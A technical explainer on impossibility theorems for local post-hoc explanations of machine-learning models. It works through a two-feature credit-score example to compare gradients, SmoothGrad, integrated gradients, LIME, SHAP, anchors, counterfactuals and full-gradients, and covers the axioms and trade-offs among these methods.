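# Impossibility results for local post-hoc explanations of learned functions

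## What is a local explanation of a learned function, and what do people want from one?

A local post-hoc explanation describes why a trained model gave a particular output for a particular input. "Post-hoc" means that the explanation is produced after training, without changing the model. "Local" means that it concerns one input rather than the model as a whole. For example, a bank that uses a model to score loan applications might attach to each refusal a list of the applicant's details with a number beside each, or a sentence about what would have led to approval. A body of impossibility theorems now shows that such explanations cannot combine certain properties, or that readers cannot draw certain conclusions from them.

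A learned function f is a trained model treated as a fixed map. It takes an input made up of several numbers, called features, and returns a score. A local explanation concerns one input, x₀, with features x₁, x₂ and so on. The explanation is an object that depends on f and x₀, such as a list of numbers, a rule or another input. The person who receives it usually does not know f, but may know what kind of function it is, such as a decision tree of limited depth or a neural network. The function class is the set of functions that f might be, given that knowledge, and the impossibility results depend a good deal on how large it is.

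People want explanations for different reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imagine a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor checks this against medical knowledge before acting. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better one next time.

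### A worked example

A function of two features is enough to tell most of the methods apart:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁) + 0.5·x₂

The function f can be read as a credit score, where x₁ is the applicant's years in the present job and x₂ is net savings in some unit. The score rises one point per year until x₁ = 1 and then stops rising with x₁, which engineers call saturation. It also rises half a point per unit of x₂. The x₁ part is a one-variable example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), and the second feature is added here. The input to explain is (2, 1), which scores 1.5. An applicant at (0, 0) scores 0, so the difference is 1.5, with 1 coming from x₁ and 0.5 from x₂.

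### Explanations that give each feature a number

Feature attributions are the most common kind of explanation, and the simplest of them is the raw gradient, the vector of partial derivatives of f at the explained input:

∇f(x₀) = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …)

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the score changes when that feature alone moves by a tiny amount. At (2, 1) the gradient is (0, 0.5), so another month in the job would not change the score. But job tenure still contributed to the score despite its zero entry, since an applicant with no tenure would score a full point less. Sundararajan and colleagues built their example to make this objection to gradients.

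Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its feature, giving xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. The argument for multiplying is that if f is a weighted sum of the features, the product is exactly the feature's contribution to the sum. However, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a feature whose value is 0 always gets 0. If black is encoded as 0, the explanation for a picture of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. In the worked example the product is again (0, 0.5), with the first entry still 0 because the slope there is 0.

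Smilkov and colleagues were mainly after a different fault. In image classifiers the partial derivatives can swing sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person, and a picture of the raw gradient tends to look like noise. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n randomly perturbed copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x₀) = (1/n)·[∇f(x₀ + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x₀ + εₙ)]

Each ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In the example with σ = 1, about 16% of copies have x₁ below 1. The slope in x₁ is 1 for those copies and 0 for the rest, so averaging many copies gives about (0.16, 0.5). With σ = 0.1, almost none do, and SmoothGrad gives essentially the raw gradient. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20% of the image's range of values worked well and that using more than 50 copies changed little. They judged the results by eye because they had no ground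 truth.

Integrated gradients (IG) address saturation by bringing in a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For images it is often the all-black picture. The method averages each partial derivative along the straight line from the baseline to x₀, then multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x₀) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x₀ − x′)) dα

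Along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the slope in x₁ is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, so x₁ gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. The slope in x₂ is 0.5 throughout, so IG gives (1, 0.5). These attributions depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline were (1, 0), x₁ would get 0, because the function is already flat in x₁ from there. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows on linear models that an all-zeros baseline can give odd results, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. With the average person as the baseline, someone of average height gets 0 for height.

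LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, needs no derivatives. It recodes the input as a string z′ of ones and zeros, each marking a component (a word, say, or a patch of an image) as present or absent. It then queries f on many such partial versions z of the input and fits a simple function g to the answers by minimising

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x₀, z)²/σ²) shrinks with the distance D between z and x₀. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, for instance by forbidding more than K non-zero weights. When g is linear, its weights are the attribution. If "absent" means "set to 0" in the example, the four partial versions of (2, 1) score 0, 1, 0.5 and 1.5. The function z′₁ + 0.5·z′₂ fits all four exactly, so LIME gives (1, 0.5) whatever the distance weights, provided K is at least 2.

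Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain among players. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S have their actual values, and let d be the number of features. The attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

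where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In words, features join one at a time, and φᵢ is the average jump in v when i joins, over all possible orders. What remains open is how to fill in the features that have not yet joined. Baseline SHAP takes them from a single baseline x′. Interventional SHAP draws them from their marginal distribution, usually that of the data, and averages. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe this kind of averaging as baseline SHAP with a random baseline. In the example with baseline (0, 0), x₁ adds 1 whether it joins first or second and x₂ adds 0.5 either way, so the result is (1, 0.5). If half the population sits at (0, 0) and half at (2, 1), interventional SHAP gives (0.5, 0.25), because half of the comparisons are between the applicant and an identical one.

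Lundberg and Lee originally defined v(S) as the average score among inputs that share the known feature values, and used the marginal version as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal version is the right definition. They take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with two binary features that always agree and are equally often 0 and 1. At (1, 1) the original definition gives x₂ an attribution of 1/4, although f ignores x₂, because learning x₂ reveals x₁. The marginal version gives 0. It is called "interventional", a term from causal inference, because it mimics setting some inputs of f by hand while the others vary as they normally do.

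IG and baseline SHAP agree on the worked example, but they can differ when features interact. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1, 0) because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation gives (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed IG, concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

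The table sets the saturated input beside one below the saturation point, with baseline (0, 0) wherever a method needs one.

| Method | At (2, 1), where f = 1.5 | At (0.5, 1), where f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | (0.16, 0.5) | (0.69, 0.5) |
| IG, LIME, baseline SHAP | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Gradient times input matches IG at (0.5, 1) because f is linear all the way from the baseline to that point.

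### Rules and alternative inputs

Anchors and counterfactuals explain a classification, so suppose that the bank approves an application when f is at least 1. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as an if-then rule that x₀ satisfies and that nearly guarantees the same classification for any other input satisfying it. The rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same classification as x₀, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. The method looks for wide coverage among rules that are precise enough (at least 95% in the paper's experiments). One rule from the paper's lending data predicts a bad loan whenever the applicant's FICO credit score is 649 or lower. In the worked example, "x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0" has precision 1, while "x₁ ≥ 1" alone covers more people but fails for everyone in debt. Rules are attractive because, unlike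 a list of weights, they make clear which other inputs they apply to.

A counterfactual explanation is an input as close as possible to x₀ that gets a different classification. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. For the approved applicant at (2, 1), the nearest refusal lies just below x₂ = 0 with x₁ unchanged, about 1 unit away. Any refusal with less than a year in the job is at least 1.34 units away. The counterfactual therefore singles out savings, while IG gives its larger number to job tenure. Neither is wrong, since IG divides up the rise from (0, 0) and the counterfactual shows the smallest change that leads to refusal. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that, in practice, a heuristic search produces the counterfactual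 and may miss the closest one. They call any input with the other classification a weak counterfactual, and a closest such input a strong one.

### The properties people ask for

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to f(x₀) − f(x′), or to f(x₀) minus the average score if the baseline is a distribution. Sundararajan and colleagues say this matters when the score's numeric value is used, as with an insurance premium. IG and SHAP are complete. The raw gradient is not, because its entries at (2, 1) add up to 0.5 instead of 1.5.

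Linearity concerns functions that are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls a method linear if feature i of such a sum gets the attribution it would get if fᵢ were the entire model. People want this because an explanation should not mix up features that the model keeps separate. Sundararajan and colleagues use a broader condition, that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models be the same weighted sum of their attributions. This implies the narrower condition if features that don't affect f also get 0. Since fᵢ has only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). Every complete and linear method therefore gives feature i this attribution in the full sum, which is (1, 0.5) for the two features in the worked example.

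Robustness means the explanation changes continuously as the explained input changes. People want it because two nearly identical applicants should get nearly identical explanations. The raw gradient is not robust at x₁ = 1, where its first entry drops from 1 to 0. The first entry of IG is min(x₁, 1), which is continuous.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, introduced recourse sensitivity for users who want to act on an explanation. A user has a goal, such as a given increase in the score, and can move x₀ by at most some distance, perhaps only in certain features. If any permitted change reaches the goal, the attribution must point towards one that does. The attribution's length does not matter, and it may be anything if no permitted change reaches the goal. Suppose the applicant at (2, 1) needs another half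 point and can move a distance of 1.1. The applicant must increase savings by at least 1, and the raw gradient points straight in that direction. IG gives the direction (1, 0.5), and moving as far as possible that way raises the score by only about 0.25.

People want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it matches what f does near the input, since otherwise it describes some other model. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an attribution as the slopes of a linear function g and measure how well g approximates f over a chosen neighbourhood. The neighbourhood shrinks to a point for the raw gradient, and it is a Gaussian cloud for SmoothGrad, the segment to the baseline for IG, and the set of partial inputs for LIME. The linear function through (2, 1) with slopes (0, 0.5), for example, equals f wherever x₁ ≥ 1 but is too high by 1 at x₁ =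 0.

Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that merely repeats the prediction f(x₀). It is faithful but worthless, because the user learns nothing new from it about the model's behaviour on other inputs. They therefore ask that an explanation be informative, meaning that it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible.

### What an impossibility theorem asserts

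Some of these demands conflict. The theorems that prove this differ in the order of their quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"). The main result of Fokkema and colleagues is that there is a continuous f for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust, so switching methods cannot achieve both properties for that f.

A different form of impossibility result is that every method of a certain kind fails on some f in the function class. This can be true even when every function has a method that works. If method A fails only on f₁ and method B only on f₂, someone who knows which function they have can choose a method that works on it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a worst-case result of this kind for complete and linear methods. For any such method, and any rule that uses its attribution of a feature to decide between two ways f might behave near x₀, a rich enough class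 contains a function for which the rule is right at most half the time. The rule may still do better on the particular f a user has.

Neither form implies that every f is hard to explain. Linear functions are the usual exception. If the user knows that f is linear, the gradient w and the score f(x₀) determine it everywhere, because f(x) = f(x₀) + w·(x − x₀). Bilodeau and colleagues remark that most attribution methods identify linear models correctly, so their impossibility result has to assume a richer class. Fokkema and colleagues note that a linear classifier allows attributions that are both robust and recourse sensitive when the user wants to reach a preferred class.

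Günther and colleagues prove statements about every f in a class, at almost every input, but they quantify how much a user can learn, which depends on the class. If the user knows only that f is differentiable, a gradient is uninformative even when f is linear, because the user can't tell that it is. In the worked example, someone who wrongly assumed that f was linear would use the score 1.5 and the gradient (0, 0.5) at (2, 1) to predict a score of 1 for the applicant at (0, 0), whose actual score is 0.

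## Can one method have every desirable property at once?

Many of the properties people want are compatible, and some sets of these properties, or axioms, hold for exactly one method. Defenders of SHAP and integrated gradients often cite such uniqueness theorems, but the two methods give different attributions because their supporters start from different axioms.

### The axioms behind Shapley values

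Shapley's theorem uses four axioms about v(S), the score with only the features in S filled in:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to v with all features minus v with none.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets 0.
- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in v get equal attributions.
- Linearity, in the broader sense: it applies to any weighted sum of v's.

The case of two features shows why only one method satisfies dummy, completeness, symmetry and linearity. If v is 0 when no feature is present, it is the sum of three parts: v({1}), which appears when feature 1 is present, v({2}), which appears when feature 2 is present, and an interaction c = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}), which appears only when both are present. By dummy and completeness, feature 1 gets all of the first part and feature 2 gets all of the second. By symmetry, they split c equally. By linearity, each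 feature's total is the sum of its shares, so feature 1 gets v({1}) + c/2, which is its Shapley value. With more features, v splits in the same way into one part for each group of features, and the members of a group share its part equally.

This argument determines the attributions only after someone has chosen v. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this choice matters a lot, using the version of SHAP that averages over inputs sharing the known feature values. If no other training example shares any feature value with the explained input, knowing one feature is enough to identify the input, so every feature gets the same attribution, whatever f is. They found that adding a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes dataset was enough to make the attributions equal, even though their linear model ignored seven of the ten features. The attributions still satisfy the axioms for v, but they violate dummy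 for f because features that f ignores can get nonzero attributions.

Sundararajan and Najmi also correct a claim in the paper that introduced SHAP. Lundberg and Lee had argued that symmetry follows from completeness, a zero for missing features and a monotonicity condition called consistency. The counterexample is a method that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in v. It satisfies those three conditions, but for x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with features that are almost always 0 in the data, it gives nearly all the credit to the last feature added.

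### The axioms behind integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to satisfy a longer list of properties. The list includes completeness, linearity and dummy, now stated for f itself. It also includes a form of symmetry, under which two features get equal attributions if swapping them never changes f and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Sensitivity requires a feature to get a non-zero attribution if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and have different scores. The raw gradient fails this requirement at a saturated input.

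The last axiom, implementation invariance, requires equal attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Any method that depends only on f satisfies it, but some methods that pass attributions backwards through a network layer by layer do not. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with Deep SHAP, a layered version of SHAP, for x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with an all-zeros baseline. A network that multiplies x₁ and x₂ first gets attributions of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and one that multiplies x₂ and x₃ first gets (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Baseline SHAP, applied to the whole function, gives each input 1/3.

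IG belongs to a family called path methods. Let γ(t) be a path that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and reaches the input when t = 1. The attribution of feature i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt

A path method moves the input from a baseline to its actual value and attributes to each feature the part of the change in f that comes from that feature's movement. By the chain rule, these parts add up to the total change, so the method satisfies completeness. Integrated gradients (IG) uses the straight path, while Baseline SHAP averages over all paths that switch the features one at a time.

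Sundararajan and colleagues made two uniqueness claims that turned out to be false as stated. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second was that only the straight path preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as baseline SHAP, also satisfy the axioms.

### What the later corrections changed

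Even completeness needed a more careful statement. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that it can fail when f is only continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so IG would attribute nothing to a feature responsible for the whole rise. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere on the path. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input, provided that f is differentiable at almost every point of the path. This covers common networks unless the path runs along a kink.

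Lerma and Lucas also found the gap in the claim that a path method must always take the straight path to satisfy symmetry. For f = x₁·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), a path gives x₁ the area under its curve and x₂ the area above it, so a path that bends away from the diagonal can treat the two features unequally. This argument applies only when the features have equal starting values and equal final values. Otherwise, the symmetry axiom requires nothing, and a method can use any path. Lerma and Lucas construct a method that takes the straight path in the first case and a curved one in the second. This disproves uniqueness, though they call the method artificial and see no reason to use it.

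The first claim failed for a different reason. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the claim to a theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project, where costs never fall when someone demands more and nobody pays a negative share. A model's score can fall as a feature rises, so negative attributions must be allowed, and this also allows paths that double back. Take f = x₁·x₂ again, and a path that goes once around the unit square anticlockwise from (0, 0), then runs along the bottom and up the right side to (1, 1). The attributions are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to 1 as they should, but x₁ gets a negative number even though raising it never lowers the score.

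To exclude this, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if f never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values. For continuously differentiable functions, they prove that a method has this property together with completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of path methods whose paths never double back. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make f non-decreasing, applies the cost-sharing theorem, and then uses linearity to subtract the added function's attributions. They extend the result to common neural networks, again with a condition on paths that run along kinks.

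IG and baseline SHAP both belong to this family, so singling out IG takes more axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that IG is the only method with completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units or zero point, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the attributions. Proportionality applies when f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, and it requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value. The paper also repairs the symmetry claim by adding affine scale invariance. This works because rescaling turns every case into one where all features start at 0 and end at 1, and there the symmetry axiom does force a straight path.

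*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the agreement between several lists of axioms as evidence that IG is a canonical path method. It adds that IG still depends on assumptions, because each theorem assumes a particular kind of attribution from the start.

### The same axioms, different answers

For f = x₁·x₂² at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both features equal t along the straight path, so the slopes are t² in x₁ and 2t² in x₂. IG averages these slopes over the path and gives (1/3, 2/3). Neither feature raises the score by itself, so baseline SHAP treats the whole increase as an interaction, splits it equally and gives (1/2, 1/2). Both methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. An even mixture of the two also satisfies all four axioms and gives (5/12, 7/12). Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy them when features are continuous.

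Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG divides any product of powers measured from the baseline among its features in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. With x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101. They regard an equal split as naive, but it is reasonable if a feature can only be present or absent, since x₂² and x₂ are then equivalent. IG uses gradients at inputs where features are only partly present, which may not correspond to anything real. Baseline SHAP also evaluates odd inputs, such as patchworks of photograph and black pixels when the baseline for a photograph is black. IG evaluates dimmed copies of the picture in that case.

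| Function, with baseline (0, 0) | Input | IG | Baseline SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂² | (1, 1) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | (180, 36) | (170, 46) |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0) | (0.45, 0.45) |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1.1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The second row, from Sundararajan and Najmi, illustrates proportionality. IG divides the score 5 to 1, the ratio of the feature values, and baseline SHAP does not. The last two rows show that IG lacks demand monotonicity. This property requires that if raising a feature never lowers f, then raising it in the input never lowers its attribution. When x₁ goes from 0.9 to 1.1, its IG attribution falls from 0.9 to 0. Baseline SHAP always has demand monotonicity, because raising such a feature cannot reduce any of the jumps that baseline SHAP averages.

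A method with completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality must be IG, and IG does not have demand monotonicity, so no method has all six properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention a similar result for cost sharing and suspect that attribution has no single best method either.

Which property matters more depends on the features. Proportionality is hard to give up when the features are amounts of the same thing, such as money from several accounts. It means little for a sum of age and income, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks more natural in cost sharing than in machine learning. Demand monotonicity matters if someone will compare an applicant's explanations before and after a pay rise. Practical limits also affect the choice. IG needs gradients, so it does not work on tree ensembles, while exact Shapley values take a great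 deal of computation when there are many features.

### Completeness against weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found a conflict between completeness and a property of the raw gradient. Many neural networks are built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant called a bias. Such a network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and on each region

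f(x) = w·x + b

for some weights w and constant b. Weak dependence requires the attribution to be the same at every input in a region and to depend only on that region's w and b. The idea is that f follows a single rule there, so the explanation should not change either.

If completeness has its usual meaning, the proof is short. Suppose w is not zero, and pick two inputs x and y in the same region with different scores. Completeness implies that their attribution totals differ by f(x) − f(y). Weak dependence implies that their attributions are identical, so the totals are equal, which is a contradiction.

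Even f(x) = x₁ is enough for this, but the conflict could seem to be only a difference in units. For a linear function, multiplying the slopes in the gradient by the distances from the baseline gives the contributions that completeness requires. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore use a weaker notion of completeness that allows any such conversion. It requires only that some fixed formula recover f(x) − f(x′) from x, x′ and the attributions at both points. They prove that weak dependence rules out even this weaker notion.

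The proof uses the fact that, with d features, a region has d + 1 parameters (d weights and one constant), while an attribution has only d numbers. If the attribution varies continuously with the weights and the constant, two different choices (w, b) and (w′, b′) must share an attribution. Suppose two functions are identical except on this region, where one equals w·x + b and the other w′·x + b′, and the baseline is in another region. (The definition allows f to jump at a border.) The formula's inputs are the same for both functions, so it returns the same difference for both at every x in the region. But two different linear functions cannot be equal throughout a region, so the formula is wrong for at least one of them.

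Srinivas and Fleuret do not state the continuity condition, but the proof depends on it. Without it, a method could store two numbers in one, with no loss of information, by interleaving their digits. No one would want to read such an attribution, so the condition rules out little of value.

The functions min(x, 1) and min(x, 1.5) both have slope 1 at the baseline 0 and slope 0 at the input 2, so their gradients match at both points. Yet from the baseline to the input, the first function rises by 1 and the second by 1.5. The difference comes from where each function bends, which is set by its constant and can't be recovered from these gradients. The conflict disappears if the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region, or if the network has no biases.

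IG keeps completeness and so must give up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With baseline (0, 0), IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). They find it counter-intuitive that the more important feature appears to change even though the function is 3x₁ + x₂ at all three inputs. The result is a mistake only if the reader takes the numbers for local slopes, because IG divides up the whole rise from (0, 0), and x₂ contributes more of the rise up to (1, 1).

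### Escaping by explaining the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret's own method, full-gradients, provides the missing room by attributing to the biases as well as the features. For a ReLU network with biases b₁, b₂ and so on, they prove that

f(x) = Σ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bⱼ·∂f/∂bⱼ

The proof treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so multiplying all its inputs by k > 0 multiplies its output by k. Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives the formula. The explanation consists of the slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ and the bias terms bⱼ·∂f/∂bⱼ, and both are constant on each linear region.

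The credit score from the worked example has two biases, a and b, both equal to 1, when written as

f(x₁, x₂) = a − max(0, b − x₁) + 0.5·x₂

At (2, 1) the slopes are (0, 0.5) and the bias terms are 1 for a and 0 for b. The formula gives 0·2 + 0.5·1 + 1 + 0 = 1.5, the correct score. At (2, 3) the explanation is the same, and the formula gives 2.5, which is also correct. The slopes and bias terms alone do not always add up to the score, so full-gradients are complete only in the weaker sense. No method can be both complete in the strict sense and constant on a region where f varies.

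This workaround sacrifices implementation invariance, a drawback that Srinivas and Fleuret do not discuss. One can also write the x₁ part of the score as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − 1), which is the same function with a single bias of −1. At (0.5, 1), the first version has bias terms 1 and −1, while the second has a single bias term of 0, so the explanation depends on how the network implements the function. The explanation may also be of little use to the applicant, because at (2, 1) it assigns the point that IG credits to job tenure to a constant inside the model.

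For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine all the terms into one picture, called FullGrad, and acknowledge that this loses the guarantee. FullGrad did well in their tests. On ImageNet photographs, blacking out the pixels it ranked lowest changed the network's output less than doing the same with the gradient, SmoothGrad or IG. But the best way to combine the terms varied with the test. A version that discards signs did well on the photographs but poorly when the task was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, where it matters whether a pixel counts for or against a digit.

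### Rankings that must survive retraining

A different theorem concerns what happens when someone trains the model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, start from a non-negative importance φⱼ(f) for each feature j in each model f, such as the average size of its SHAP value over many inputs. They want to turn these numbers into a ranking with three properties:

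- Faithful: if φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f), the ranking for f puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model f.
- Complete: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other.

"Complete" here means that there are no ties, not that attributions add up. "Stable" refers to changes in the model, unlike robustness, which refers to changes in the input.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For any two features j and k in a correlated group, there are models f and f′ whose attributions rank them in opposite orders, with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). In the simplest case, features x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, so the models f = x₁ and f′ = x₂ make identical predictions on it but rely on different features.

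Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it puts either j above k or k above j. If it puts j above k, then because it is stable, it does so for f′ as well. But φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′), so a faithful ranking for f′ must put k above j, which is a contradiction. If it puts k above j, it contradicts faithfulness at f in the same way.

This argument applies whenever the Rashomon property holds, whether or not the features are correlated. Caraker and colleagues argue that the property holds when two features play the same role in the data, because swapping them in a good model then gives an equally good model with the importances exchanged. Correlation alone is not enough for the property to hold. In their simulations, features with equal effects changed places in about half of the comparisons, but features with unequal effects never did, even at a correlation of 0.95.

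The problem is common on real data. The team trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models, differing only in random seed, on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), there was at least one pair of correlated features whose order was reversed in more than a tenth of the models. A dataset counts if it has even one such pair, so the result does not mean that most rankings in those datasets were unreliable. This criterion also helps explain why the figure was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

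Their remedy is to average the importances over many independently trained models and to accept ties. With 25 models, the share of reversals fell below 1%. However, the average describes the training procedure, not the model in use. In the two-model example, x₂ gets as much importance as x₁, even when the model in use is f = x₁.

Caraker and colleagues formalised their work in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The code contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. The impossibility theorem uses none of these axioms. It takes the Rashomon property as a hypothesis, so the computer has checked that the conclusion follows from the property, but not that a particular set of trained models has it.

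Other results in the paper do rely on the axioms, some of which specify how often boosted trees split on each of several correlated features. These imply that the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the others, where ρ is the correlation. At ρ = 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the measured ratio of splits was 1.99 for the shallowest trees and 1.90 for trees of depth six. A proof checker cannot detect a mismatch between axioms and measurements, though it did find two contradictions in an early version of the axioms.

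### One function or several?

The ranking theorem does not limit how well features can be ranked for one fixed function f. Ranking them by φⱼ(f) is faithful, and it is complete unless two importances are equal. Caraker and colleagues also say that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking and that problems arise when someone retrains or compares models. A local attribution at one input can likewise be ranked faithfully for a fixed f, because the proof uses only the order of the φ values.

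Two conflicts arise for a single f. Attributions cannot both add up and stay constant on a linear region where f varies. For certain continuous functions, no method can be both robust and recourse sensitive.

The other conflicts appear only when the same method has to explain several functions, although no model has to be retrained. For min(x₁, x₂) alone, baseline SHAP satisfies both demand monotonicity and proportionality, because proportionality does not apply to a function that does not depend on the sum. The two properties conflict when the method must also handle functions such as (x₁ + x₂)³. Similarly, Srinivas and Fleuret's theorem about recovering the score needs two functions with the same attribution, because there is nothing to recover if f is already known.

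Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about what complete and linear attributions reveal about a function near the input is also of this kind. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe it as proving that no method can be both complete and linear, but IG and SHAP have both properties.

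## Can one explanation be accurate at every distance from the input?

The axioms for SHAP and IG do not require an attribution to predict f at other inputs. Han and colleagues treat such prediction as the whole purpose of an explanation. They define an explanation as a simple function g fitted to f around x₀, and prove that no such g is accurate on every set of inputs unless f is itself simple.

### Explanations as fitted functions

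In their framework, called local function approximation, the user chooses a class G of simple functions, a neighbourhood and a loss. The neighbourhood is a probability distribution over perturbations ξ, each of which turns x₀ into another input x_ξ. The loss ℓ measures how far g is from f at x_ξ. The explanation is the member of G with the smallest average loss:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

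A valid loss averages zero exactly when f and g are equal throughout the neighbourhood. If g is linear, its slopes w are the attribution.

Han and colleagues fit eight methods into this scheme, including C-LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features, adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of removing them. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP computes SHAP by fitting a linear function. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to 0 and records how much the score falls. In the table, ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication, and the baseline is all zeros.

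| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x₀ + ξ, with ξ ~ Normal(0, σ²) | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ + ξ, with ξ ~ Normal(0, σ²) | Gradient matching |
| Raw gradient | x₀ + ξ, with ξ ~ Normal(0, σ²) and σ → 0 | Gradient matching |
| IG | ξx₀, with ξ ~ Uniform(0, 1) | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | ξx₀, with ξ ~ Uniform(a, 1) and a → 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | x₀ ⊙ ξ, with ξ made of 0s and 1s, drawn from the exponential kernel | Squared error |
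| KernelSHAP | x₀ ⊙ ξ, with ξ made of 0s and 1s, drawn from the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion | x₀ ⊙ ξ, with a single 1 in ξ, at random | Squared error |

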